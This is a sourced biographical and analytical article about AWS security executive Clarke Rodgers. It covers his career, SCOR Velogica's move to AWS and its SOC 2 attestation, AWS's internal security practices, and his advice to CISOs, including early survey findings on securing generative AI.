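# Clarke Rodgers: Career and Public Advice on Cloud and AI Security

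## Career and roles

Clarke Rodgers is a security executive at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Before joining AWS in 2016, he was a chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's systems and data, at the reinsurer SCOR, where he oversaw the move of one of its businesses onto AWS. At AWS he has advised senior executives of large customers, written for the company's blogs and hosted a long-running series of interviews with security leaders. His recent public work deals increasingly with generative AI and AI agents, which complete tasks by taking actions in other software. Amy Herzog was AWS's own CISO in March 2026, when Rodgers interviewed her for the AWS podcast episode *Beyond Human Identity* (2026).

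Most public information about Rodgers comes from AWS or companies that do business with it. The fullest account is *Clarke Rodgers*, a profile on AWS's site. ADAPT, a conference organiser in Australia, reprints it word for word on its speaker page. 2nd Watch, the consultancy that helped SCOR move to AWS, wrote up the project as a customer case study. Interviews by journalists also have commercial ties. theCUBE, the video programme of the technology news site SiliconANGLE, has interviewed Rodgers at Fal.Con, the annual conference of CrowdStrike, a security company and AWS partner. SiliconANGLE disclosed in *AWS bets on risk-based cybersecurity to balance control and agility* (2025) that AWS had sponsored the segment.

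Relying on AWS for job titles and dates is a minor problem, since AWS knows whom it employs and in what roles. Its judgements call for more caution. AWS calls the SCOR migration "a resounding success", but it is assessing its own product, and a conference page that reprints the sentence is not independent confirmation.

### Before AWS

Rodgers began his career in the US Marine Corps. He studied management information systems at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. AWS gives no dates for either and doesn't mention a degree.

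The years that followed are hard to reconstruct because no public biography names an employer before SCOR. In *Clarke Rodgers*, the author page on its security blog, AWS credits him with more than 20 years in IT operations and security. In a longer profile, it counts more than 20 years in "security, risk, and compliance roles". The first description would include some years outside security, since IT operations is the work of keeping systems running. Without a record of his earlier jobs, there is no way to tell which description is more accurate. The longer profile also lists three professional certifications, in general information security (CISSP), managing a security programme (CISM) and privacy (CIPP).

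SCOR, Rodgers's first employer on record, is a multinational reinsurer, a company that takes on part of the risk other insurers have accepted. InsuranceNewsNet's *SCOR Announces New Members to Its Life Americas Management Team*, a company announcement, ranked the group as the world's fourth largest reinsurer, with a life business that served insurers in the United States, Canada and Latin America. One of that business's products was Velogica, which 2nd Watch describes as an automated life underwriting system, software that helps an insurer decide whether to accept an applicant for life insurance and on what terms. Such a system needs a security chief because it handles very sensitive personal data.

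A CISO's job is part technical and part managerial. *Security leadership*, an AWS page for executives, describes a security leader as someone who puts protective measures in place, deals with immediate threats and prepares for later ones. A CISO decides who may access which systems, chooses the controls that enforce those decisions, leads the response to security incidents, and explains the remaining risk to the chief executive and the board. A CISO must also satisfy regulators, auditors and clients. This was important at Velogica, where one goal of the 2015 migration to AWS was to obtain a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's report on a service provider's security controls.

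AWS has described the scope of Rodgers's job at SCOR in three ways. The career list in his profile reads "CISO Velogica - SCOR Global Life Americas", which is one unit within a regional business. The AWS security blog describes him as CISO for the "North American operations" of an insurance and reinsurance company. *Executive Insights*, an AWS page that introduces its advisers, describes him as the CISO for a multinational insurer, without specifying a region or unit.

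The narrowest description of Rodgers's role is the most credible because it is the only one that names both the unit and its parent, and it matches the billing for a talk he gave in 2016, close to the events. He may have had wider duties, since companies sometimes ask the security chief of one product to cover others, but there is no public evidence of them. The difference affects how much weight to give his experience, because securing a single underwriting system, even one with sensitive data, is a smaller and more uniform task than securing all of an insurer's offices, employees and ageing applications across a continent.

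AWS says Rodgers joined in 2016 but does not give the month. He still appeared publicly as SCOR's CISO on 14 June that year, so he probably changed employers in the second half of the year, although conference billings can lag behind a job change.

### Titles at AWS

AWS does not date Rodgers's titles, so their order has to be inferred from the pages that list them. "Cloud Executive Advisor", specialising in security, risk and compliance, is directly above the SCOR post in his profile's career list, so it was probably his first title at AWS.

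Rodgers's next titles, "Enterprise Security Strategist" and "Enterprise Strategist", seem to have been two names for the same job. *Clarke Rodgers*, his author page on another AWS blog, lists his posts from newest to oldest. He is "Enterprise Strategist" in the introduction to an early guest post about securing AWS at large scale. Two later articles have "Enterprise Security Strategist" in their bylines, and a still later one, on reporting to boards of directors, has "Enterprise Strategist" again. All of these posts predate the blog's roundup of 2021.

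Rodgers probably held the title Director of Enterprise Strategy by August 2023. AWS gave him that title in its introduction to an interview with CJ Moses, then the company's CISO, and says Chris Betz started as CISO that month. This dating is slightly uncertain because AWS sometimes rewrites the introductions to old interviews. Firmer evidence starts with Techstrong TV's *Saying No to Insecure IT Projects with AWS’s Clarke Rodgers* (2024), dated 6 February. SiliconANGLE's *How building a security culture at AWS aims to drive trust* (2024) also used the title that October. Rodgers used the title for himself in AWS's *Security is in Our DNA* (2025), a March 2025 interview with AWS chief executive Matt Garman.

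Rodgers had moved to the Office of the CISO by 18 September 2025, when a photo caption placed him there (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The office is the group within AWS Security that works with customers' security, risk and compliance executives. He therefore moved between March and September 2025.

AWS's undated pages cannot narrow the range. In AWS's *AI Agents*, an interview with the chief information officer of the security company Abnormal AI, the heading places Rodgers in the Office of the CISO, but he introduces himself as Director of Enterprise Strategy. AWS has since put the new title on the Garman interview too, although Rodgers plainly used the old one when they recorded it. In 2026, another AWS page still used an old title, Enterprise Strategist, and ISSA's *Clarke Rodgers*, a speaker page of the Information Systems Security Association, still used "Enterprise Security Strategist".

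In September 2026, AWS's page for security leaders still listed Rodgers as part of the Office of the CISO, and there is no sign of a later change. That affiliation doesn't give his rank, so it is unclear whether he is still a director.

### What the two jobs involve

An Enterprise Strategist is a former senior executive whom AWS employs to advise the executives of its large customers. AWS said in 2021 that each strategist had 100 to 200 customer meetings a year, generally with the customer's most senior leaders. They discuss digital transformation, which covers budgets, staffing and company culture as well as moving systems to the cloud. The strategists also write articles on the topics that come up most often.

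The arrangement is appealing because the adviser has done the customer's job. AWS describes the strategists as "all former C-Suite", meaning that each once held a chief officer's post, but the short biographies in *Executive Insights* only partly support this. They include a former chief information officer of the US immigration service and a former chief technology officer of A+E Networks, but also a former vice president of Live Nation and a man with 24 years in technology and human resources at Amazon. Of the 14 entries on the page in April 2024, only Rodgers's mentioned a CISO post.

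That background shaped his share of the work. In an article written after the 2021 roundup, Rodgers said he spent most of his time with customers on either general digital transformation or security, compliance, risk and privacy. By May 2024, he wrote on *Conversations with Security Leaders*, the AWS page for his interview series, that security and compliance took up most of that time. Customers regularly asked him which common mistakes to avoid, how AWS had dealt with a particular vulnerability, and what other companies in their region had done to comply with a given regulation.

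Enterprise Strategists advise customers, but AWS pays them. Garman told Rodgers in March 2025 that customers' interest in migrating and modernising their systems was "a huge tailwind to the growth of the business". A strategist who encourages a hesitant executive to move to the cloud may well be giving sound advice, and Rodgers had taken the same step himself as a customer, but AWS gains from the decision whether or not the advice is sound.

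In the Office of the CISO, Rodgers typically meets other CISOs, whereas a strategist might as easily meet a finance chief. AWS describes his current job as working with executives in security, risk and compliance on how AWS can strengthen their defences and on what the cloud makes possible. The office also sits in a different part of the company. Its head is Hart Rossman, an AWS vice president of security who also runs the company's Customer Incident Response Team, according to a speaker biography on Sched, a site for conference programmes. AWS Security also organises closed meetings for customers' security chiefs, called CISO Circles. Non-disclosure agreements and the Chatham House Rule cover these meetings. Under the rule, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it.

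Information is supposed to flow both ways between AWS and its customers. Rodgers told theCUBE in September 2025 that he enjoyed the office because he could hear from customers and then "influence AWS at scale". As an example, he said customers had asked how to keep personal data from leaking through the AI models on Bedrock, AWS's service for using models from various developers, and AWS had added safeguards. He did not say what part he had played in that decision.

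The 2025 move may have changed less for Rodgers than the job titles suggest. As a director, he was already spending most of his time on security, and he continued to host the same kind of interview for AWS after the move.

### The shared responsibility model

Much of Rodgers's advice in either role depends on what AWS calls the shared responsibility model, in which AWS secures the cloud itself and customers secure what they run in it.

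In their March 2025 interview, Garman told Rodgers which security tasks AWS customers are responsible for. He said they need not worry about the physical security of data centres or about the hypervisor, the software that lets several customers share one physical computer while keeping them apart. They do have to look after their own applications, encrypt their data and guard the keys to their accounts. They must also restrict the root account, the master login with full power over everything the customer has on AWS, and set permissions for everyone else.

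AWS is responsible if an intruder breaks out of one customer's share of a machine and into another's. But if a customer's employee accidentally publishes an access key and a stranger uses it to copy a database, the customer is at fault, even though the database is stored on AWS's computers.

AWS also sells tools for the customer's share of security. Rodgers mentioned several to theCUBE, including GuardDuty, which monitors for signs of an attack, and Security Hub, which gathers security findings in one place. The customer remains responsible for switching them on and acting on what they find. AWS has no product of its own for protecting endpoints (the laptops, servers and other devices that connect to a network), and for those Rodgers pointed to partners such as CrowdStrike, at whose conference he was speaking.

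The model qualifies the belief that AWS puts at the centre of his profile, that most organisations can be more secure in the cloud than in their own data centres. Garman went further in the interview, saying that most customers who keep data on their own premises are less secure because AWS spends billions of dollars on protections that they do not buy for themselves. This is a good argument about data centres and hypervisors, where few companies could match that spending. But the spending does not protect a customer who gives too many people the root password, so a company that moves to AWS still needs a CISO.

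## Moving SCOR Velogica to AWS

Rodgers said in a talk on 14 June 2016 that security questionnaires from life insurer clients were slowing sales at Velogica, SCOR's automated underwriting unit in Charlotte, North Carolina. This problem led to the migration to AWS, which he oversaw.

The insurers had good reason to ask, because an intruder could have learned a great deal about many applicants. According to *StoneRiver, Inc. and SCOR Global Life Americas Solution to Accelerate Underwriting Cases*, a company announcement on PR Newswire, Velogica checked an applicant's driving record, prescription history and file at MIB, through which life insurers share information about applicants. It compared these with the application and recommended a decision, 95 percent of the time without a human underwriter. SCOR had launched the product in 2004 and advertised decisions in under a minute in *Velogica®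 Processes One Millionth Life Insurance Policy Application*. By the time of Rodgers's talk, Velogica had issued more than 2.5 million recommendations.

Questionnaires take time because each client can ask different questions, and the client must still trust the supplier's own answers. A SOC 2 report from an outside auditor can replace much of this work, since the supplier can show the same report to every client.

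### What a SOC 2 Type 2 report contains

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) designed SOC 2 for companies that handle other companies' data. Chris Halterman of the accounting firm Ernst & Young explained the new report in *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (Journal of Accountancy, 2011). SOC 2 is based on five principles: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security means keeping intruders out, and availability means keeping the system running as promised. Processing integrity means handling data completely and correctly, which for Velogica would include applying the right rules to the right applicant. Confidentiality covers any information the company has agreed to restrict, while privacy covers personal information from collection to destruction.

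The company's management chooses which of the five principles the auditor will examine, and for which services, so two companies with SOC 2 reports may have been examined quite differently. AWS's biographies of Rodgers do not specify which principles Velogica's report covered. The AICPA has also changed the detailed criteria since then, with a major revision in 2017, according to arc42's *SOC 2*, a reference page on software quality.

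Management first describes the system, including its software, staff, procedures and premises. It also states in writing that the description is fair and that the controls meet the chosen principles. The auditor then gives an opinion on those statements.

In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges only whether the description is accurate and the controls are well designed. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period of time, and describes the tests and their results. Suppose a company has a rule that employees lose access within a day of leaving. For a Type 1 report, the auditor would check that the rule exists and would work if staff followed it. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might also pick some people who left during the period and look up when their accounts were closed.

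Two recent reports illustrate the difference. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers the controls at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, as of 1 August 2025. The Type 2 report on Discourse (2026), which hosts online forums, covers 1 June 2025 to 31 May 2026. A longer period gives stronger evidence, but Halterman noted in 2011 that there was no generally accepted minimum. AWS does not give the period for Velogica.

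AWS's main biography of Rodgers says that Velogica received SOC 2 "accreditation", a word 2nd Watch's case study also uses. The correct term is "attestation", which appears in the biography on AWS's security blog. ISO, the international standards body, defines accreditation as formal recognition that a certification body operates according to international standards. Velogica assessed life insurance applicants and did not certify other organisations.

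A SOC 2 report is an opinion signed by a licensed accountant, with the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. It is not a certification either, as Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, stressed in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. An auditor's opinion can come with reservations, and even a favourable report may list controls that failed some of the tests, whereas "accreditation" suggests one fixed standard that every holder has met.

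The public knows that Velogica's SOC 2 report exists but cannot check what the auditor found. *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) explains that a SOC 2 report is for readers who know enough about the system to understand the report, such as clients, prospective clients and regulators. Limiting the report to these readers suits a company trying to reassure insurers.

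The quality of such reports also varies. KPMG, an accounting firm with its own SOC practice, advises clients in *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) to treat a supplier's report as the start of their checks. It warns about auditors who mostly ask staff whether a control works, or who look at only one example. One alert from a monitoring tool shows that the tool raises alerts, but not that anyone dealt with them over the following months. Pawlicki described a worse problem, in which some software vendors allegedly promised favourable opinions and drafted standard reports that accountants signed without doing the work. Nothing suggests that this happened at Velogica, whose report is about a decade older.

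### Why Velogica moved, and who did what

If Velogica had sought a SOC 2 report while SCOR hosted the system internally, SCOR would have had to document and test everything down to the locks on the server room. Moving to AWS could reduce that work because, under the carve-out method, a company can leave a supplier's controls out of its own examination, and its clients can consult the supplier's report for those controls. AWS does not say whether Velogica's auditor used this method, but reducing the work is a plausible reason for a unit that wanted a SOC 2 report to change its hosting first.

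In a quotation on AWS's profile of him, Rodgers gives another reason for security teams to move, arguing that the automation and visibility available in the cloud should attract "every understaffed or underfunded security team". In a cloud account, software can read the settings of each server and database, which staff might otherwise do by hand. KPMG describes tools that now collect audit evidence this way and monitor hundreds of controls continuously. However, a tool may confirm that encryption is on for every database it monitors but miss a database that nobody connected to it.

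SCOR shared the work with three suppliers. AWS provided the data centres and computers and secured them, under its shared responsibility model. 2nd Watch helped SCOR design, test and carry out the migration, then helped manage the application. Alert Logic, a security company, monitored the new environment. SCOR remained responsible for Velogica itself and for deciding who could see applicants' data.

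AWS describes the migration as "all-in", and only the desk phones, printers and internet connection stayed outside AWS. The new environment included Amazon WorkSpaces, which could run the staff's desktops on AWS's computers and display them on employees' own devices. This keeps files off office machines that someone could lose or steal. The project covered only Velogica, not the rest of SCOR.

2nd Watch also lists the main protections. The system ran on a private network within AWS and encrypted stored data, so a thief who took a disk could not read it. Staff had only the access their tasks required, a rule known as least privilege. They also had to log in with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

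SCOR also had to trust each supplier. A customer of Velogica's size can hardly inspect AWS's data centres, so it has to rely on outside audits, just as insurers would rely on audits of Velogica. According to AWS's *SOC FAQs*, Ernst & Young now audits AWS, which publishes SOC 2 reports twice a year, each covering the previous 12 months. Those reports cover only AWS's part of the work, not whether 2nd Watch or Alert Logic is careful or whether the customer has set up its own account properly.

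### Results

The attestation is the migration's best-supported result. Both of AWS's biographies of Rodgers mention it, and AWS's security blog specifies that it was Type 2, the more demanding kind. It was also the project's stated goal, so the migration succeeded by that measure.

The other benefits are less certain. AWS says the move brought higher availability, more operational agility, and better security with less operational work, but it gives no figures for any of these. Comparing hours of downtime in the year before the migration and the year after would be an easy way to support the availability claim. AWS also says nothing about sales, although slow sales were the original problem. A report that answers clients' questions in advance should speed up negotiations, but there is no public evidence of how much time it saved Velogica.

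The only figure is SCOR's projection, reported by 2nd Watch, that the move could eventually cut the cost of hosting and supporting Velogica internally by up to 30 percent. A company considering a similar move would want to know what SCOR actually paid a few years later, and whether the estimate included the migration and the fees of 2nd Watch and Alert Logic.

SCOR seems to have been content with the cloud in general. When it later announced Velogica's launch in Finland with the insurer Aktia, it called the product "cloud-based" but did not name the cloud provider.

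### Are most organisations safer in the cloud?

AWS's profile follows this case with Rodgers's belief that most organisations can be more secure in the cloud. Velogica is weak evidence for that because it was one small unit with one main product, and only the customer and its suppliers have described the project. There are no published figures on security incidents before and after the move, and there is no similar unit that stayed off AWS for comparison.

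In the new environment, SCOR also used MFA, least privilege and encryption, had a specialist firm watching for attacks, and was preparing for an audit. A company can do all of this in its own data centre, so if Velogica became safer, these measures may have contributed more than the cloud did. The outside help also complicates Rodgers's argument about understaffed teams, because a small team that moves without hiring a firm like 2nd Watch or Alert Logic has to learn an unfamiliar system alone.

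Independent data gives the claim some support. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, the telecommunications company, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, most of them from 2025. Exploiting software vulnerabilities was the most common way in, accounting for 31 percent of initial access. Organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the critical vulnerabilities that the US government lists as already under attack, and the median time for a full fix was 43 days. AWS patches the layers that it runs, so a customer with fewer machines of its own has less to patch. The customer must still patch its own applications, and often the operating systems beneath them.

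Insurance claims suggest the same thing. The insurer At-Bay's *2026 InsurSec Report* (2026) drew on more than 100,000 policy years of claims data. Among the 2025 ransomware attacks whose starting point At-Bay could identify, 73 percent came through a VPN, the software or device that lets staff connect to a company's network from outside. The share was 38 percent in 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*. Many companies run their own VPNs, and a company that moves everything to the cloud may be able to retire them. But companies can also use VPNs to reach private networks in the cloud, so the figure isn't a clean comparison between cloud systems and those that companies run themselves.

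The evidence on how well customers secure their cloud accounts is much less encouraging. Verizon examined how quickly third parties, the outside companies that supply others with services and software, fixed security gaps in the cloud. Only 23 percent of them fully fixed missing or badly configured MFA. Resolving half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions found took almost eight months. These figures are directly relevant to Velogica because it was a third party to the insurers that sent it applicants' records. Third parties played a part in 48 percent of all the breaches, and in 34 percent of those in finance and insurance. Verizon, quoted by TechTarget, attributes many of these incidents to insecure logins or a "lack of least privilege enforcement", both of which SCOR had adopted protections against.

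Cloud accounts also create a new risk, because attackers can steal the access keys and AWS's protection of its data centres does not stop them from using those keys. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* reports that in 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP tampered with the code repositories of several widely used software tools and collected AWS access keys from the systems that built software with them. The group later sold the access to ransomware gangs.

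Encryption doesn't solve the problem either. *HSM and TPM Failures in Cloud* (2025), a paper on the specialised hardware that protects encryption keys, concludes that this hardware cannot keep data safe in a badly configured cloud environment. If a program has permission to read a database, the system decrypts the data for it, so an intruder who takes over the program can read the data too. The paper also cites a 2021 survey by the software company Sonatype in which 36 percent of respondents had experienced a serious cloud leak or breach in the past year. The survey is old and Sonatype sells security products, so the explanation of how encryption fails is more useful than the survey.

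A proper test of Rodgers's claim would compare breach rates among similar companies inside and outside the cloud. Verizon's executive summary does not give these rates, because it counts breaches but not the companies that could have suffered one. An insurer is better placed to calculate them, since it knows how many customers it covers and how many make claims.

The word "can" in AWS's version of the claim is therefore important. A company that controls access carefully and pays someone to watch for attacks, as SCOR did, can plausibly become safer by letting AWS run its data centres and hardware. It is much less plausible that most companies become safer just by moving, because so many suppliers leave known permission errors in place for months.

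## Explaining AWS's security practice to executives

Executives considering a move to AWS often asked Rodgers how the company handled its own security, as he had when he was a customer. Many hoped to copy AWS's methods, which he tries to describe in much of his writing and interviewing for the company.

### How AWS describes its own security

*Security at AWS* is the oldest article on Rodgers's AWS author page. It largely summarises a talk that Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's CISO, gave in 2017 at re:Invent, the company's annual conference. The article is undated, but SummitHQ, a vendor, quoted it in a blog post, *Cloud security is easier now than ever before*, apparently in 2019.

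Rodgers explained in the AWS article that Andy Jassy, then chief executive of AWS, held a weekly security review with the CISO and all the senior vice presidents. There were strict deadlines for fixing open issues. The CISO also met the owners of individual services every week. A new service could not launch with a known security issue open, but Rodgers wrote that AWS very rarely had to delay a launch, because security staff worked with developers from the start.

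That explanation is plausible, but lenient reviewers would also cause few delays. Rodgers gave no figures and did not define an "issue". Most large software products have some known minor flaws, so AWS presumably decides which ones matter. Garman described a looser rule in March 2025, telling Rodgers that AWS won't ship a product that falls short of "the right bar" in security.

At AWS, everyone from vice presidents to developers had security, risk or compliance goals. AWS also set minimum requirements that teams could not negotiate, such as running Amazon Inspector, which looks for software vulnerabilities, on every virtual server. Teams also had goals for removing people's access to systems and data, which limits what an employee, or a thief with that employee's password, can leak. Rodgers had taken a more modest step as a CISO preparing for a SOC 2 examination. He added a paragraph on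 security to every job description and had all employees accept their descriptions again, he said in TechTarget's *AWS on why CISOs should track the metric of no*.

With millions of customers and more than a hundred services, AWS could not hire enough people to watch everything by hand, so it used software to discard malformed network traffic from attackers and to keep private storage private. Software could also investigate and close most security tickets without an engineer.

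Rodgers joked that he would love to describe a hidden security operations centre with large screens and blinking lights, but AWS didn't have one. Instead, staff in Seattle, Herndon (Virginia), Sydney and Dublin took turns on duty, one person at a time, in six-hour shifts. If that person did not answer an alert in time, the system paged a second person and then their superiors, up to the CISO if necessary.

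Greiner, in *AWS Ups the Ante for Security on Its Platform at re:Invent*, also reported that AWS had a single engineer on call, but with four-hour shifts. AWS may have changed the shift length, or one account may be wrong. Greiner was reporting a talk by Schmidt, so the article is not independent evidence that the arrangement worked.

That one person is a poor guide to staffing for other companies. In AWS's *The CEO’s Role in Security Leadership*, former chief executive Adam Selipsky told Rodgers that AWS had thousands of people who worked only on security, which would not make economic sense for most companies. Rodgers mentioned several tiers of security operations analysts at AWS in his September 2025 interview with theCUBE. Either the operation has grown, or the person on duty was only the first to receive urgent alerts.

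Automation also requires programmers. CJ Moses, who succeeded Schmidt as CISO, told Rodgers in an AWS interview that he looked for "builders", people who write software to get rid of repetitive work. Otherwise, he said, a company might need ten people to search logs by hand. Rodgers pointed out that customers can buy the same tools AWS uses, but someone still has to connect them and decide what they should do.

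### The interview series

In an AWS article introducing the series, Rodgers explained that he started interviewing AWS's security leaders because he could not answer every customer individually. The first season probably ended in 2022. AWS now calls the series *Conversations with Security Leaders* and presents it as a behind-the-scenes look that can help customers build their own security programmes.

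Episodes are usually one-on-one conversations, which AWS releases as videos or podcasts, often with transcripts. The first guests were specialists, including Chad Woolf on compliance and Hart Rossman, now head of the Office of the CISO, on measuring security operations. More senior executives followed, including Moses and Selipsky.

The *AWS Executive Insights* episode list on Play Podcasts dates four of Rodgers's interviews to the first half of 2025. He spoke to Schmidt, by then Amazon's chief security officer, in February and to Garman in March. In May he interviewed Chris Betz, then AWS's CISO, and Tom Scholl, an engineer who works to stop people selling attacks that flood websites with traffic. The list also shows Herzog and George Gerchow, chief security officer of Bedrock Data, as his guests in March 2026. The description of Gerchow's episode gives Rodgers's title as Senior Principal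 in the Office of the CISO, so he probably no longer had the title of director by then.

Rodgers wrote after the first season that the series did not market AWS's services. The Garman interview seems inconsistent with that claim. Garman said security set AWS apart from other cloud providers and recommended an AWS tool for modernising old systems. Rodgers added that companies need their data in the cloud to use many generative AI tools, which is true of the tools AWS hosts but is also a sales argument.

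Rodgers works for AWS and rarely presses the AWS executives he interviews. He did not ask Selipsky or Garman how often AWS had delayed a launch or what problems the weekly review had missed. The interviews are still good evidence of what AWS's leaders want their staff to do. Accounts spanning three chief executives' tenures and more than five years also make it likely that the weekly review is a real and lasting practice, but they cannot show that it reduces AWS's security failures.

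Outside assessors check some of AWS's work. Ernst & Young conducts SOC 2 audits, and AWS says that HITRUST, which assesses how companies protect sensitive information, certified 170 AWS services in its 2024 assessment cycle. These assessments can give customers some confidence in controls such as encryption and restricted access. They are less useful for judging whether the chief executive's meeting prevents mistakes or whether junior staff feel safe reporting them.

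Figures on how often AWS repeats an error would give customers a better way to judge it. In his article on the series, Rodgers wrote that mistakes will happen, but the same mistake should not happen twice. He described a process in which staff keep asking why something went wrong until they find the underlying cause, then engineer a fix.

### The weekly review and Garman's advice

Selipsky gave Rodgers the clearest account of the weekly security review, which he ran with Betz. They examined the two or three most important issues from the past week. Staff wrote a summary of each issue, with its status and next steps, and the people directly involved attended.

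Garman told Rodgers that almost all of these issues were near misses that AWS had caught in time or other protections had contained. Executives discuss what to do, then pass the lesson to the 50 or 100 other teams that might have the same weakness. For example, if one team discovers that an old test account can still read live data, the others can check their own accounts.

This only works if people report their problems. Garman said that an employee who expects the executives to shout will try to hide a mistake, and Rodgers agreed that the meeting should focus on "the issue and not the person". Selipsky made the meeting sound tougher, saying that it was sometimes uncomfortable and that executives spoke openly about behaviour that needed to change. A manager can insist on a fix without punishing the person who found the problem, but an engineer explaining a flaw to the chief executive may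 feel blamed anyway. Engineers who have been through the meeting could best describe how it feels, but Rodgers spoke to the executives in charge.

Rodgers suggested another benefit, that employees take security more seriously when they hear that the chief executive spends at least an hour a week on it. Garman replied only that this was "probably true".

Garman wants his CISO to tell him about urgent problems immediately, and considers two hours too long to wait. A quick warning gives the company more time to bring in the right people and contact customers. He recommended that customers' chief executives make sure their CISOs hold a similar weekly review, since AWS cannot secure customers' applications for them.

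Garman expected AI to help both attackers and defenders, and to give AWS more to protect. He worried that companies would rush out AI products and leave security for later, and said he would not accept that at AWS. Rodgers replied that adding security at the end "never seems to work". Garman said that doing so also costs both the cloud provider and the customer much more, and referred to recent examples on the market without naming them.

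Moses had given Rodgers a better example from AWS's early years. His team first tried to keep customers' networks apart by adding to existing technology, but this could not handle AWS's scale or a heavy attack. The team started again with a new design, which AWS launched in 2009 as Virtual Private Cloud.

That is good evidence for building in something as basic as the separation between customers. But "never" is too strong for security in general, since SCOR moved Velogica to a more secure environment 11 years after launching it, and Rodgers regards that project as a success.

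### Advice on boards and cloud services

In *CxO Insight*, Rodgers gave CISOs five tips for reporting to board directors they might see only one to four times a year. The article probably dates from 2021, since the AWS blog lists it just before that year's roundup.

- Lead with what the security programme has done for the business, and put statistics on patching and vulnerabilities in an appendix.
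- Describe risks in terms that directors already use, such as lost revenue or damage to the company's reputation.
- Measure the company against a recognised security standard, so that directors can compare it with its competitors.
- Find out about the directors' backgrounds and get to know them outside meetings. One CISO asked a competitor's CISO for advice about a director who sat on both boards.
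- Keep directors informed between meetings, for example with a newsletter about security.

To illustrate the second tip, Rodgers imagined a business unit that had failed to patch 325 Linux servers while attackers were exploiting a new vulnerability. He advised the CISO to tell the board how much of the unit's revenue or customer growth was at risk next quarter, and that a temporary defence would need unplanned money or work, rather than open with the servers.

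Directors can act on that more easily, but the revenue estimate is the hardest part to get right, and Rodgers did not explain how to calculate it. A careful CISO would give the board both the estimate and the number of unpatched servers, because someone can check that number.

Rodgers wrote more broadly about buying security tools in AWS's *CISO Insight*, subtitled "Every AWS Service Is a Security Service". The piece cites a talk from re:Invent 2020 and came before the article on boards, so it dates from late 2020 or 2021. AWS then had more than 175 services and classed 25 of them as security, identity and compliance services. Rodgers argued that virtually all the others could help with security too.

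WorkSpaces, the remote desktop service that SCOR used, can stop employees from copying company files to a USB stick. Systems Manager lets administrators work on a server without leaving a remote login port open to attackers. Lambda runs code only when a customer needs it, so an intruder has no permanently running server to attack.

His main example was Goldman Sachs, where two engineers wanted to give administrators access only when they needed it and to record what they did. No single AWS service did all of this, so the engineers built a tool from several, including Lambda and a database service.

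The advice could save money if a company already pays for a service that meets its needs. But Goldman Sachs could spare two engineers to build its tool, and a smaller company might do better to buy a finished product that the seller maintains. Rodgers criticised security vendors for using fear to sell expensive proprietary products, but AWS's services are also proprietary, and AWS earns more when customers use more of them.

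### When security should say no

In February 2024, Techstrong TV promoted an interview in which Rodgers would explain why saying no was the most powerful tool in cybersecurity. In September 2025, he told theCUBE that security teams were "not just the people there to say no".

In a Techstrong TV interview (2024), Rodgers said that CISOs wanted to stop being the "department of no" and start saying "yes, but", meaning that they would support a project if the business understood the risks and let them put protections in place. He used the same phrase at CrowdStrike's 2024 conference, as SiliconANGLE reported. The Techstrong TV host, not Rodgers, said that Rodgers wants CISOs to say "no" more freely, so Rodgers had not changed his mind. The host also later called "no" one of the most powerful words in any language.

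Rodgers thinks CISOs must refuse some requests. The security team should say no if developers ask it to open every firewall and drop passwords to make their work easier. A refusal is harder to defend when the project would be safe enough with protections the company hasn't put in place.

He therefore advises CISOs to count their refusals and record the reasons, a measure he calls the "metric of no". Suppose a product manager expects a new product to earn $10 million, but the security team blocks it because a last-minute scan finds critical vulnerabilities. The CISO can use a record of such cases to ask for automatic checks earlier in development. Developers would then fix the problems sooner, and the security team would have less reason to refuse.

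The number of refusals could mislead executives if they looked at it alone. Rodgers told TechTarget that when CISOs banned cloud services 10 or 15 years earlier, employees used them anyway without telling security. A company with that problem might record fewer refusals each year because employees had stopped asking.

Some security specialists think the profession has become too reluctant to refuse. The blog post *saying no*, on ramimac.me, argues that a security team that stops refusing requests can let the company take on too much risk and end up with more work than it can handle. Rodgers's "good noes" partly answer this objection. He also said that a modern CISO can't say no to generative AI. Given what happened with the cloud, that is sensible advice against banning the technology outright, but using it to justify approving every AI project would be dangerous. Rodgers told CISOs to start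 by asking what the business wants to use generative AI for, which leaves room to refuse a particular use.

It is less clear who should have the final say. Rodgers told TechTarget that the business owns the risk and the security team advises, so a business leader could presumably overrule a CISO's refusal. AWS describes a stricter rule for itself, under which a known security issue stops a launch and the chief executive will not trade security for speed. A customer that adopts "yes, but" without a similar rule would have a weaker safeguard than the one AWS describes.

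## Advice on generative AI and AI agents

Rodgers thinks a CISO can't refuse generative AI, but that doesn't settle how to secure it. In 2024 he mostly warned companies that they were neglecting the problem. By September 2025 he was more specific about AI agents, advising companies to treat them like any other account on their systems.

### The 2024 research with IBM

In *Securing Generative AI*, an AWS podcast episode from 18 June 2024, Rodgers and two IBM guests discussed new research by their companies. According to AWS's summary, 76 percent of generative AI projects "aren't being secured".

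The figure comes from the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Securing generative AI*, which lists Rodgers first among its five authors. IBM released the study on 6 May 2024, according to a post by Ahluwalia (2024), an IBM vice president and co-author. IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 200 executives in the United States in the third quarter of 2023. All of them knew at least something about generative AI and came from organisations that were already testing or using it.

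The executives' answers implied that 24 percent of current projects had "a component to secure the initiatives", and AWS's 76 percent is the remainder. The study includes several of its survey questions, but not that one. *Der CEO-Leitfaden zur generativen KI*, the German edition of an IBM Institute for Business Value guide from October 2023, apparently uses the same survey but presents the figure as a forecast that 24 percent of projects "will include a cybersecurity component within the next six months". TechTarget (2024) reported it as a share of respondents instead of projects. AWS elsewhere called security "a weak point" in 76 percent of initiatives.

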